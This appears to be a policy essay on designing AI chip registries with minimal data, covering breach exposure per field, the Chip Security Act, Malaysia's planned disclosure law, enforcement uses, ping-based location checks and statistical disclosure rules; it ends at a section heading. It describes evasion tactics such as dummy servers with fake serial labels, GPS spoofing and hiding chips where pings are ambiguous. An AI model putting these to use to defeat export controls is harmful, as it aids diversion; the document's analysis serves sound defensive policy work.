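# Data minimization and coarse records in the design of AI chip registries

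## What a compute registry records and what a breach would expose

A compute registry is an official record of advanced AI chips or clusters, their holders and their locations. A government agency or a third party acting on the government's behalf can keep it. No national compute registry has yet produced enforcement data, so most of the measured evidence on how to design one comes from older registers of things such as firearms, chemicals, telephone traffic and health data. Draft laws still give a fair idea of what a chip registry would contain.

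An AI chip is a processor built for AI work in data centers, such as Nvidia's H100. Chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts measure their total computing capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e), each equal to the capacity of one H100. A thousand chips that are each 2.5 times as fast as an H100 count as 2,500 H100e. A cluster is a group of chips linked by a fast network so that they can work on one problem. A site is one data center at one address. One site can house several clusters, and one company can run many sites.

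Governments want to know who holds advanced AI chips because training the largest AI models takes many thousands of them, and because chips are physical objects that someone must buy, ship, house and power, which makes them easier to track than software. Since October 2022 the United States has required licenses to export advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces those controls, worries mainly about diversion, the movement of chips to a place or user that their export authorization does not allow. A government that regulates AI training, or signs a treaty about it, would also want to find undeclared clusters. A registry gives inspectors a record to compare with what they see. If it lists 5,000 chips in a building and they count 4,000, they have reason to investigate. A registry that holds less data may reduce the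 authority's enforcement power, meaning its ability to detect, locate and prove violations.

### The fields, one by one

An entry is the registry's record of one holder or one site. A full entry might have nine fields, and an intruder could use each of them differently.

- Serial number: smugglers with a list of genuine numbers could put them on dummy chips, so that a count during an inspection comes out right.
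- Model: an intruder can work out how capable the holder's equipment is, and which known firmware flaws to try on it.
- Owner: a criminal learns whom to extort, and an intelligence service learns whose employees to approach.
- End user: this is the organization that runs its work on the chips, often as a tenant, so a competitor could read off a cloud company's customer list.
- Address: thieves and saboteurs need this before anything else, and so would a military planner in a war.
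- Quantity: a foreign government could rank the sites by importance and add up a rival's total capacity.
- Power supply: the name of a substation points a saboteur to equipment outside the fence, where the site's own guards may not be watching.
- Transfer history: past resellers and warehouses show a smuggler which routes have gone through without questions.
- Location checks: someone who has diverted chips could see whether the authority has noticed, and perhaps how long remains until the next check.

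Some fields can also be inferred from others. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them draw up to 7 megawatts, excluding cooling and the rest of the servers. Deleting the quantity from an entry therefore hides little if the power rating remains. A vague location also hides little if the entry names a company with only one data center in the province.

A breach would probably add less than it first seems to what outsiders can already learn about the very largest sites, because companies announce them, planning authorities publish files on them, and anyone can buy satellite photographs of them. It would reveal more about mid-sized sites that no journalist has written about, and about facts that a photograph cannot show, such as the tenant's name or the exact number of chips. It could also reveal that a list of sites is complete. If a hypothetical registry held one entry for each of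 100 large sites, a thief who copied it would get 100 addresses and good reason to believe that there are no other large sites. Public lists seldom offer that assurance, since nobody faces a penalty for leaving something off them.

A breach is a realistic risk at the Commerce Department, the department most likely to hold such a record. In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft traced to China got into email accounts there, including that of the secretary, Gina Raimondo.

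### The optional record in the Chip Security Act

The registry proposal closest to becoming law is a single optional clause in a US bill. The most recent full text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 28 June, which Representative Huizenga of Michigan submitted as an addition to the annual defense bill. Under its main provision, the Secretary of Commerce must, within a year of enactment, require every covered chip that leaves the United States to have a "chip security mechanism", some means of verifying that nobody has diverted it to a "destination of concern". That term covers countries under a US arms embargo and any others the Secretary names.

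The mechanism need not be electronic. The text allows periodic audits or inventories at the end user's approved premises, or periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, made by a US-headquartered company or another entity that the Secretary considers reliable. Another option is ping-based location verification, which limits how far away a chip can be by timing its reply to a server at a known place. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the ping is at most 1,000 kilometers away. An audit records an address and a list of serial numbers, while a ping records a circular area that contains the chip.

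Under the enforcement powers, the Secretary "may" keep a record of covered chips that includes the location and current end user of each one. The Secretary may demand information for it from anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, physical security, distribution, export or licensed transfer. The requirements cover only chips designed or marketed for data centers, and they do not apply to chips inside the United States. A stolen copy of the record would therefore reveal the locations of data centers in other countries, many of them presumably friendly to Washington, but no American sites. The host countries would bear much of the risk of a breach, even though they do not run the database.

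The June text does not specify how precise a "location" must be, so a country, a street address and a position in a rack would all count. It also sets no limit on how long records are kept, so an entry for a chip that its owner scrapped years ago could stay on file indefinitely. The text does restrict access by applying a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main US export control statute, which limits the public release of licensing and enforcement information. That section binds officials and helps against a journalist's records request, but it does not stop a hacker. The bill also requires the Secretary to "prioritize mitigation of confidentiality and cybersecurity risk", but this applies to work on later, enhanced chip security mechanisms and not to the record.

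The clause on an optional record of location and end user has changed little since the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), which Senator Cotton introduced on 8 May 2025, but the text around it has changed. The 2025 bill required license holders to report a chip found somewhere other than the location in the license application, and BIS has to know the approved site to use such a report. The June 2026 text lets the Secretary require reports when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of a destination of concern. A coarser record that names only the country might be enough for that purpose, although it would not reveal a transfer to the wrong user within an approved country, which can still break export law. The requirement to supply information has also expanded from license holders to almost everyone who handles the chip, and each of them will presumably keep a copy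 of what they send.

As of 4 December 2026, Congress had not released the final text. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that the bill and two other export control measures were set to go into the Senate's version of the defense bill. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last sign-off needed to attach them to the final package, according to the reporter Maggie Eastland. Her unnamed sources said that the three bills had changed little and that the package could appear within days. The June wording is therefore the best available guide to the record clause, though the final wording may differ. The defense bill has passed every year for half a century, but Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks—and testing Trump's truce* raised the prospect of a showdown between Congress and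 the president over the chip measures.

### Malaysia's planned disclosure and the American order of 2023

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 12 November 2026 that a planned law would require data center operators to disclose, among other things, their electricity consumption and the number of GPUs (the most common type of AI chip) they import. The Jakarta Post reported that the requirement will cover only GPUs subject to US export controls. The government expects to bring a data center bill before parliament in 2027. The timing is partly due to a US rule that took effect on 19 November, which gives data centers that sell large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China 90 days to obtain a US license.

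Because only US-controlled chips must be declared, the registry omits some equipment, which limits the data it holds even if nobody designed the rule for that purpose. Malaysian officials would not learn the country's total computing capacity from these declarations. An intruder might still estimate part of the undeclared capacity from the electricity figure. Suppose a site reports 20 megawatts and declares 10,000 H100s. The chips account for 7 megawatts, and doubling that to cover the rest of the servers and the cooling gives 14. The other 6 megawatts may power chips that the operator had no duty to declare, or ordinary computing.

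End users are harder to record. The ministry does not yet have details of operators' customers based in China and is still collecting customer information. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, said that operators had never had to disclose this information and that most are bound by confidentiality agreements. Colocation operators, which rent space and power to other firms for their machines, may not know who ultimately uses the computing. A registry's end-user field can therefore hold information that is both sensitive and inaccurate.

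The United States briefly had a reporting requirement for clusters on its own soil. President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 instructed the Commerce Department to require companies and other organizations to report the existence, location and total computing power of any large computing cluster they acquired, developed or possessed. The order set a minimum size for reporting but no standard for how exact the location had to be. BIS proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 and had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

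Biden's order covered large computing clusters in the United States and asked for very little information about each. Stolen reports would have revealed where the clusters were, but no serial numbers or customer names. The Chip Security Act, by contrast, covers individual chips abroad and could lead to a file on every one.

### Data minimization, from persons to facilities

Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, is the best-known legal statement of the idea that one should collect no more data than one needs. The law has applied since May 2018. Under the article's principle of data minimization, personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. Under its principle of purpose limitation, collectors must specify their purposes and not use the data in ways incompatible with them. Under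 storage limitation, they may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as those purposes require. In practice, collectors can test for data minimization by writing down the purpose and checking, for each field, whether the purpose would fail without it.

The GDPR protects personal data, so in a European registry of data centers, Article 5 would apply to the name and telephone number of a site manager and to hardly anything else. The registry can still use the article's data minimization test, but its reason for doing so has to be the damage a breach would do rather than a person's rights.

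Which fields of a chip registry pass the test depends on the registry's purpose. To catch the diversion of an exported chip, an authority needs the serial number, the approved end user and at least the country, but not the substation. Power data may be among the best clues for finding an undeclared cluster, while the serial numbers of declared chips help much less. An authority that claims both purposes can justify almost every field on the list, so it matters who writes the purpose and how narrowly.

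The comparison with personal data is also imperfect because location records of people go out of date faster than those of data centers. A record of where someone was last spring soon loses most of its value to a stalker, but a data center stays at the same address for many years.

A registry can limit what a breach would expose in five ways. Instead of a site, it can record a region, which is any larger area, such as a grid square, province or country. It can set a listing threshold, the size below which chips or clusters need not be registered. It can delete records at the end of a retention period. It can keep identity apart from location by giving each entry a code and separately storing the link table, which matches codes to named owners. And it can divide its data into compartments with their own access rights and keys, so that entry to one does not open the rest. Regions, thresholds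 and deletion reduce the amount of data there is to steal. A link table and compartments leave all the data in official hands, but an intruder would have to break in more than once to get all of it.

Proposals for chip records contain little about the precision or age of the data. The Senate bill of 2025 and the House text of June 2026 both mention confidentiality, but neither applies it to these properties. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) argues that the record should be mandatory because it would help current enforcement and could later help verify an AI treaty. Rehman disclaims any legal experience and does not discuss what a thief could do with the file. The enforcement argument holds to the extent that an authority cannot check chips against a record that was never made. The treaty argument is harder to reconcile with purpose limitation, under which possible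 future usefulness does not count as a purpose. A legislature that wants the record for a treaty could write that purpose into the law now and then debate which fields a treaty would need.

In Malaysia, Tan has asked for something closer to minimization. In his view, the immediate priority is a secure and confidential reporting channel that lets the authorities identify the affected facilities without exposing commercially sensitive information. He was thinking more of the operators' contracts with their clients than of foreign hackers, and he did not specify how the channel would work.

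## Which records enforcement uses

Designers applying the data minimization test to a chip registry need to know which fields officials would use. Enforcing rules on AI chips consists of four tasks: noticing that exported chips are missing, finding undeclared clusters, checking whether a holder exceeds a limit, and proving a case in court. Each task needs only a few of the nine fields in a full entry, and the best evidence for some tasks is outside the registry.

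### The model registry

This section uses an invented registry to calculate what each design would cost. The registry covers an imaginary country with 100 large sites, each with a different owner. Four sites have 150,000 H100e each, 16 have 15,000 and 80 have 2,000, for a total of 1,000,000 H100e. Every chip in the country is an H100, so the number of chips equals the number of H100e. The sites are in five regions.

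| Region | Sites of 150,000 | Sites of 15,000 | Sites of 2,000 | All sites | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 | 30 | 38 | 450,000 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 16 | 20 | 227,000 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 173,000 |
| D | 0 | 4 | 20 | 24 | 100,000 |
| E | 0 | 2 | 10 | 12 | 50,000 |
| Total | 4 | 16 | 80 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

The four largest sites have 60 percent of this capacity and the 80 smallest have 16 percent. Region C has a quarter as many sites as region D but 73 percent more capacity. Outside the 100 sites, another 2,000 holders, perhaps university departments and small companies, have 25 chips each. Their 50,000 chips are just under 5 percent of the country's 1,050,000.

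### Noticing that exported chips are missing

An official can spot a shortfall by comparing the number of chips a holder received with the number it still has. Journalists did this with Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power from data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia. According to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), Bloomberg calculated from the two countries' customs data that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, since its founding in 2023. Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at the company's sites, according to a Bloomberg passage quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The gap is about 50,000 GPUs, or 37 percent of the imports.

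Nvidia says that it has inspected the sites several times and that all the chips are there. Megaspeed denies any illegal shipment, and Bloomberg reported no clear evidence of one. The gap could also have an innocent cause, such as hardware waiting in a warehouse or a shipment that passed through both countries and appeared in both sets of customs data. The reporters found the gap mainly through the quantity field, using the owner field to group shipments by importer. But nobody can tell from two totals which 50,000 chips to look for.

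US officials investigated Megaspeed through its purchases. According to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, summarized in Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*, Commerce's monitoring had picked up suspicious activity, and investigators then asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company. That request concerned owner and transfer history. A month later, BIS agents checked the company in person with Singaporean law enforcement. The statement announced no charges, but on 23 November 2026 Commerce put Megaspeed on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, as CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* reported. By then Megaspeed had hired a US law firm to inventory its GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip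 probes*, and Malaysian officials were trying to find out whether its Malaysian subsidiary had re-exported any.

With a list of serial numbers for each site, an inspector could check a sample instead of counting everything. Suppose that a fraction f of the chips on a site's list has gone. If the inspector picks one serial number at random, the chance that the chip is in its place is 1 − f. The chance that n randomly chosen chips are all in place is (1 − f)^n, so the chance of finding at least one gap is:

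1 − (1 − f)^n

If 5 percent of the chips are missing, 59 random checks have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. Reaching the same chance takes 29 checks if 10 percent are missing and 299 if 1 percent are. If Megaspeed's 136,000 imports had been on such a list and 37 percent of them had really been missing, seven checks would have been enough.

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the site. Fifty-nine checks work almost as well among 150,000 chips as among 2,000, and they work very slightly better at the smaller site because the inspector never checks the same chip twice. At a holder with 25 chips, it is easier to check them all.

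The inspector has to draw the sample from the list, because a sample drawn from the racks includes only chips that are present and can't reveal a missing one. If an entry gives only a quantity, the inspector must count the whole site, which for 15,000 chips means opening or scanning 1,875 servers with eight chips each. The inspector should also select chips individually instead of by server. Smugglers tend to move whole servers, so checking all eight chips in one server reveals little more than checking one.

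The list must also be specific to the site. If an inspector draws a number from a list covering all of an owner's buildings and cannot find the chip, it may be in another building. In the model registry, 59 checks at each of the 100 sites come to 5,900 chips, or 0.6 percent of the total. A single random sample from the national list could use fewer checks, but if a 2,000-chip site had lost everything, only 0.2 percent of the country's listed chips would be missing, and the sample would need 1,497 checks for a 95 percent chance of detecting a loss that one visit to the site would reveal.

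Saving time on visits matters because few people are available to make them. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) reports that BIS has six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. Ping-based location verification could cover many more chips than inspectors can. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a policy center at Georgetown University, recommends it, with physical inspections to follow up leads. The report also recommends making a single body responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, even after the chip changes hands. Pings and inspections both depend on that information.

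For this task, a registry needs to record at least each chip's serial number and site. If it recorded only the owner and quantity, the authority could still raise an alarm like the one about Megaspeed, but it would need a full count of the chips to determine whether the alarm was false.

### Finding undeclared clusters

An undeclared cluster has no entry, so a registry can help find it only by elimination. Suppose analysts with satellite photographs of the imaginary country pick out 130 buildings that look like large data centers. If they have the addresses of the 100 declared sites, they can cross those off and investigate the other 30, some of which will be ordinary data centers with no AI chips. Serial numbers and owners' names don't help at this stage.

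An operator could also hide a cluster inside a declared site by reporting only some of the chips. The quantity, model and power supply fields help detect this. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including servers and cooling, a 150,000-chip site needs about 210 megawatts, a 15,000-chip site 21 and a 2,000-chip site 2.8. An undeclared cluster of 15,000 chips would double the power use of a mid-sized site with 15,000 declared chips, and an official could hardly miss that. Another 2,000 chips at one of the largest sites would add little more than 1 percent, about as much as a hot summer might add.

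The first lead usually comes from outside a registry. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* describes how Bloomberg read investment documents, tenders and company filings and found plans for 39 data centers in western China, which would use a total of more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips. The operators had named the chips in their own permit documents, but a permit does not prove that anyone obtained the hardware.

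Trade data can expose shipments that the parties did not intend to reveal. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. This is a tiny part of the trade that US officials suspect, and C4ADS thinks its findings almost certainly understate the problem. *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a Bloomberg report carried in The Straits Times, cites a customs record for a shipment from Malaysia to Shanghai in which the description did not match the product code. The price of $264,108 per unit was also too high for the item described, but about right for an AI server.

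For this task, a registry therefore needs only the address, the quantity and model, and the power supply. The address must be exact, or nearly so, for an analyst to match an entry to a building. Leaving out exact locations would hinder this task more than the other three.

### Checking a holder against a limit

The United States now has a limit of this kind, in the November 2026 BIS rule that helped set the timing of Malaysia's planned law. A supplier needs a license to provide advanced chips to a data center that it knows gives, or will give, a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) puts the limit at more than 12 million "aggregate total processing performance", the measure of chip speed in US export rules. That equals about 750 H100s, according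 to a TechCrunch calculation cited in *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026). The capacity counts whether it is in one data center or in several linked ones that share work.

Suppose a Chinese company rents 400 H100e at each of two linked data centers. Each center's figure is well under the limit, but the total of 800 is over it. To find the breach, someone has to know that the two centers share work and that the two customers are the same company, or subsidiaries of the same parent under different names. The check needs only the end user's ultimate parent, the capacity it can use, and a marker for linked sites, which can be a code. It doesn't need serial numbers or street addresses.

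Much of this information never reaches the government in one place. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that suppliers have to ask whether a data center's customers include companies from the restricted countries. A refusal to provide enough information counts as a warning sign, and BIS expects suppliers to keep records of these checks. A thief would have to break into many firms to collect all the records, but a customer that spreads its rentals among data centers with different suppliers may escape notice because no supplier has the others' answers.

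The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published in January 2025, never enforced, and rescinded in November 2026, had a similar difficulty. One of its exceptions let exporters ship up to 26.9 million units of the same performance measure to any one final recipient per calendar year without a license, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). That is about 1,700 H100s, so even the smallest of the model registry's 100 sites would have exceeded the cap if its owner had bought all the site's chips in one year. The cap covered shipments from all exporters combined, but each exporter knows only its own. Someone with all the shipment records would have had to add them up by recipient and year, so the date is a necessary field.

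Testing a company's total capacity against a limit depends most on the ownership field, which is also one of the hardest to fill in correctly. Nvidia says that Megaspeed has no Chinese shareholders. C4ADS, working from corporate records, describes a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. If the registry lists the wrong parent for a company, an official can add up the company's capacity correctly and still test it against the wrong limit.

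### Proving a case in court

According to Grunewald and Fist, the detailed data that would lead directly to enforcement action are the exporter's business identity, the legal identities of the people involved and the serial numbers of the smuggled devices. A criminal penalty also requires proof that the exporter broke the rules willfully. BIS can impose a civil penalty without showing that a company knew of the violation, but it has reportedly been reluctant to do so. A registry can show where a chip should have been and who was responsible for it, but it will seldom show what that person knew.

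The largest US case so far illustrates the difference. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three men over servers made by the US company Super Micro Computer (Supermicro): its co-founder Wally Liaw, Steven Chang of its Taiwan office, and a contractor, Willy Sun. The indictment describes orders placed through a pass-through company in Southeast Asia to hide that the servers would end up in China (Scannell 2026, *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion*). Prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion of servers went to that company. Epoch AI notes that the indictment explicitly places only $510 million of them in China, though other passages imply much more. Sun has pleaded guilty and Liaw denies the charges (Constantin 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The indictment does not name Supermicro, which says it is cooperating with the investigation.

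The end-user field would not have exposed the alleged scheme, because the defendants allegedly gave the manufacturer false documents. Serial numbers could have misled an inspector too. Prosecutors allege that auditors were meant to see non-working copies of the servers, some with serial number labels, while the real servers were on their way to China. They also allege that one auditor received photographs and videos instead of visiting. An inspector who samples serial numbers therefore has to confirm that each one belongs to a working chip.

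The quantity of servers did the most to undermine the cover story. Prosecutors, quoted by Epoch AI, say the pass-through company lacked the capacity to store or use the servers it was buying. An official could make the same comparison without a site visit if the registry recorded the quantity delivered to each holder and the power supply at the holder's sites. To show the defendants' intentions, prosecutors have evidence that no registry would contain, including surveillance footage of people changing the labels on boxes and dummy servers.

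Serial numbers become much more useful once somebody finds a chip where it should not be. The Straits Times article describes a rack of Nvidia's Blackwell chips that a Shanghai company had offered as collateral for a loan. Bloomberg's reporters entered the serial number from the lender's filings in a public warranty database and learned that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese manufacturer, had made the rack. Gigabyte declined to say who had bought it, so the reporters could not trace it further. They found other servers at the same site through documents that gave no serial numbers, which made those servers harder to trace. They had no evidence that Megaspeed, which has links to the site, had diverted any of the equipment there.

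A registry could supply the missing link if it recorded the first buyer of each serial number. That buyer would often be a middleman, because Nvidia sells most of its data center GPUs through distributors and other intermediaries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*. Investigators would then also need records of later transfers. Grunewald and Fist propose that companies notify BIS of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership. Before the 2024 US election, the research group Convergence Analysis had proposed a similar system in which chip makers would register each chip at manufacture and holders would report transfers. Registration would be fairly easy to enforce because Nvidia and AMD had more than 95 percent of the market. Requiring reports of sales between two foreign companies would take a drastic expansion of US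 jurisdiction, and the group expected allies to object.

Prosecutors in Singapore allege that two companies bought 917 servers in 41 transactions while having reason to believe that the servers were linked to criminal activity by the seller. The companies face 41 charges, six for one and 35 for the other, which suggests one charge per purchase. Such a case needs records of the buyer, seller, date and goods for every transaction, so a yearly total per company would not be enough.

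Proof therefore requires at least the serial number and the full transfer history, with names and dates. These fields are among the most sensitive in the registry, but a prosecutor needs them only for the chips in the case and can usually wait some days for them. An official checking companies' holdings against a limit needs far less information about each company but has to see all of them at once.

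## Recording regions instead of exact sites

A designer who wants a breach to expose less may start by recording a chip's region instead of its exact address, though this makes it somewhat harder for analysts to find undeclared clusters and for inspectors to find missing chips. A region is enough for an official who only wants to know whether an exported chip is still in the country named on its license, and ping-based location verification cannot give much more than a region anyway.

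### How a ping places a chip in an area

A ping-based check has four steps.

1. A landmark server, which is a computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, so that another computer cannot answer in the chip's place.
4. The server converts the elapsed time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

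*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, uses the speed of signals in fiber, 200 kilometers per millisecond, to limit how far a chip can be from a server. If a round trip takes t milliseconds, the chip is at most 100 × t kilometers away, so it lies within a disc around the server. If several servers ping the same chip, it must be somewhere in the overlap of their discs.

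Real signals rarely take the shortest path. IAPS gives the example of data that travels 11,050 kilometers from Moscow to New York, which are 7,500 kilometers apart, by way of St. Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki. Detours, congestion and the time the chip takes to sign all make the disc larger. If signing takes 2 milliseconds, the radius grows by 200 kilometers unless the server subtracts a known signing time. A smuggler can also add delay, but that only makes the chip look farther away.

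To make a chip look nearer than it is, a smuggler would need a link faster than fiber, such as radio, which travels at about 300 kilometers per millisecond. An authority could prevent this by using that higher speed to calculate the chip's maximum distance from a server. IAPS tried this on real ping times and found that the calculation would often fail to confirm that legitimate chips were near a server, perhaps in more than half of cases.

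How small a disc must be depends on the distance to the nearest forbidden place. Kuala Lumpur is about 300 kilometers from Singapore, so a server there needs a reply from the chip within 3 milliseconds to rule out Singapore. A server in Gdansk, Poland, needs one within a millisecond to rule out the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, about 100 kilometers away. In Seoul, 6 milliseconds would be enough to rule out Qingdao in China. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) likewise identifies holders near the border of a restricted country as the ones for whom unusually high accuracy would be worthwhile.

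Pings can't easily distinguish Singapore from the Malaysian state of Johor, where many data centers stand. Only a narrow strait separates the two, so any practical disc drawn from a ping's response time covers both. The Chinese mainland is more than 2,000 kilometers away, so a reply to a Singapore server within 20 milliseconds shows that a chip is not there. Pings can therefore show that a chip is outside mainland China far more easily than they can show that it is in the authorized country. Confirming the authorized country has become more important since November 2026, when BIS imposed license requirements on chips bound for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, as ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* explains. If a license names Singapore and the chip moves to Johor, a ping will probably not detect the move.

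The registry doesn't need to store the disc to answer either question. *5G CATS* (2026), which proposes a chip that enforces its own location limits, describes existing ping schemes as only reporting whether the chip is inside the authorized region and leaving the next step to the exporter, the regulator or an inspector. An entry could therefore consist of a serial number, an authorized region, the latest result and its date. The raw distances are more sensitive. According to IAPS, the best recent methods have a median error below 10 kilometers where landmark servers are plentiful and well spread, and that may be enough to identify a building when combined with a power figure.

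IAPS suggests that a sudden change in a chip's usual reply time could mean that someone has moved it. A registry that discards the distances and records only "inside" would show no change even if the chip had moved from one end of the country to the other. Whoever runs the servers could compare the reply times and send the registry only a warning.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* also considers a chip that works out its own location and restricts itself in forbidden areas. In principle, that design needs no central location record. The Chip Security Act would not require this design, because the bill's text rules out reading it as a requirement for a kill switch or for geofencing (tying a chip's operation to its location).

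### How accurate the method is, and where it fails

Estimates of the accuracy vary widely. IAPS gives a range of about 10 to 1,000 kilometers for delay-based methods in general. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defense of the bill, puts it at about 50 miles (80 kilometers). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls it "relatively low precision". Much of the variation comes from the distance to the nearest server, since a single server's disc must reach at least as far as the chip.

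Accuracy therefore depends partly on how much an authority spends. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each. That agrees with the $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which adds less than $1 million for the firmware. These sums are small compared with the chip makers' profits. Transformer also notes that the servers would have to be near the world's major data centers, so a list of them would be a rough map of where the chips are. Nvidia has already built an optional version that customers can install. It times messages to Nvidia's servers and can indicate which country a chip is in, according to a Reuters report relayed by The Decoder.

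The most thorough assessment so far is a September 2026 CSET study, which compared ways of checking a chip's location on whether the results were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Jacob Feldgoise, a co-author, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview in CSET's newsletter, that only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria. Mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and other forms of geolocation such as GPS fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy. IAPS had earlier reported that researchers built a device to fake GPS signals for about $200.

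In the CSET study's simulations of more than 10 million scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. This is a strong result, but it comes from a model, and the study warns that the method has "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention. It concludes that pings would produce leads and make smuggling more expensive. Feldgoise says nobody can know how much smuggling the extra expense would deter.

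Some chips never answer a ping. *Near-Term Verification Methods* points out that pings work only once someone has installed the chips and connected them to a network, so they miss chips stored in a warehouse. Some data centers deliberately have no outside connection. The bill lets these sites use audits or certifications instead, as the CAIS Action Fund notes, but an auditor must know where the site is. Some export-controlled chips also lack the secure component that signs the reply, according to the R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2*, which cites a CSET study. R Street, a think tank critical of the bill, adds that smugglers could put chips where the location estimate is ambiguous, and the strait between Singapore and Johor would be an obvious choice.

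Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that even an accurate location reveals little unless officials know who controls the chip. A chip in Malaysia can pass every location check while a Chinese company rents it over the internet.

R Street's main concern is that tracking would create new targets for hackers. One is the signing component, which would gain a network connection, and the other is the landmark servers, which would number between 39 and 500 worldwide in CSET's study. The CAIS Action Fund maintains that the signing function already exists and that a software update would use it without adding hardware weaknesses. That argument addresses the signing component but not the servers. A coarse registry fed by pings contains less to steal, but it adds a second system that has to be guarded.

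### When a region hides a site

If the registry keeps one entry per site but records a region instead of an address, how well it hides a site depends on how many similar sites share the region. In the model registry, a thief who reads "2,000 chips, region A" has 30 candidates, compared with four for the same entry in region C. The four largest sites are harder to hide, since two are in region A and one each is in regions B and C. To hide each of them among the other three, the registry would have to merge A, B and C into one region with 64 of the country's 100 sites, and a region that broad would give little information about location.

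Squares of equal size protect some sites better than others. A square 100 kilometers across in Northern Virginia contains a great many data centers, while a square that size in a desert may contain only one, which could be found by its power line. To protect sites evenly, a designer should draw regions with similar numbers of sites rather than equal areas.

A registry could go further and store no entries for individual sites at all, only a total for each region. Statistical offices have long published totals of this kind, for example for the sales of an industry in a province, and have had to make sure that nobody can work out one company's figure from them. A common test is the p-percent rule. It starts from the fact that the best-placed snoop is usually the second-largest company in the group, which can subtract its own figure from the total. Let T be the total, x₁ the largest contribution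 and x₂ the second largest. The total is unsafe if

T − x₁ − x₂ < (p / 100) × x₁

The left side is the other companies' total contribution, which is also the error in the snoop's estimate of x₁. If the error is less than p percent of x₁, the estimate is too accurate. Statistical offices choose p and usually keep it secret.

Each site in the model registry has a different owner, so each owner counts as one respondent.

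| Region | Total H100e | Two largest sites | Everyone else | Everyone else as a share of the largest site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 450,000 | 150,000 and 150,000 | 150,000 | 100% |
| B | 227,000 | 150,000 and 15,000 | 62,000 | 41% |
| C | 173,000 | 150,000 and 15,000 | 8,000 | 5% |
| D | 100,000 | 15,000 and 15,000 | 70,000 | 467% |
| E | 50,000 | 15,000 and 15,000 | 20,000 | 133% |

In region C, the owner of the 15,000-chip site can subtract its own chips from the region's total of 173,000 and learn that the largest site has at most 158,000. The true figure is 150,000, so the estimate is only 5 percent too high. The same subtraction in region B gives 212,000, which is 41 percent too high. With p set at 10, only region C fails. With p at 50, region B fails too. Even an outsider with no chips to subtract would overestimate region C's largest site by only 15 percent.

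Leaving out region C's total does not hide it if the registry keeps the national total and the other four regional totals, because subtracting those four from 1,000,000 gives 173,000. The registry would have to leave out another region's total too, or merge C with a neighbor. Merging C with E gives a total of 223,000, of which the sites other than the two largest hold 58,000, or 39 percent as much as the largest site. Merging C with D raises that figure to 72 percent.

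The p-percent rule protects a site's size but not its address, and it was designed for published tables. A statistical office that publishes a safe table still has all the companies' returns in its files, where a hacker could read them. The rule therefore limits the damage of a breach only if the registry deletes the figures for individual sites or never collects them.

### What regional totals cost an inspector

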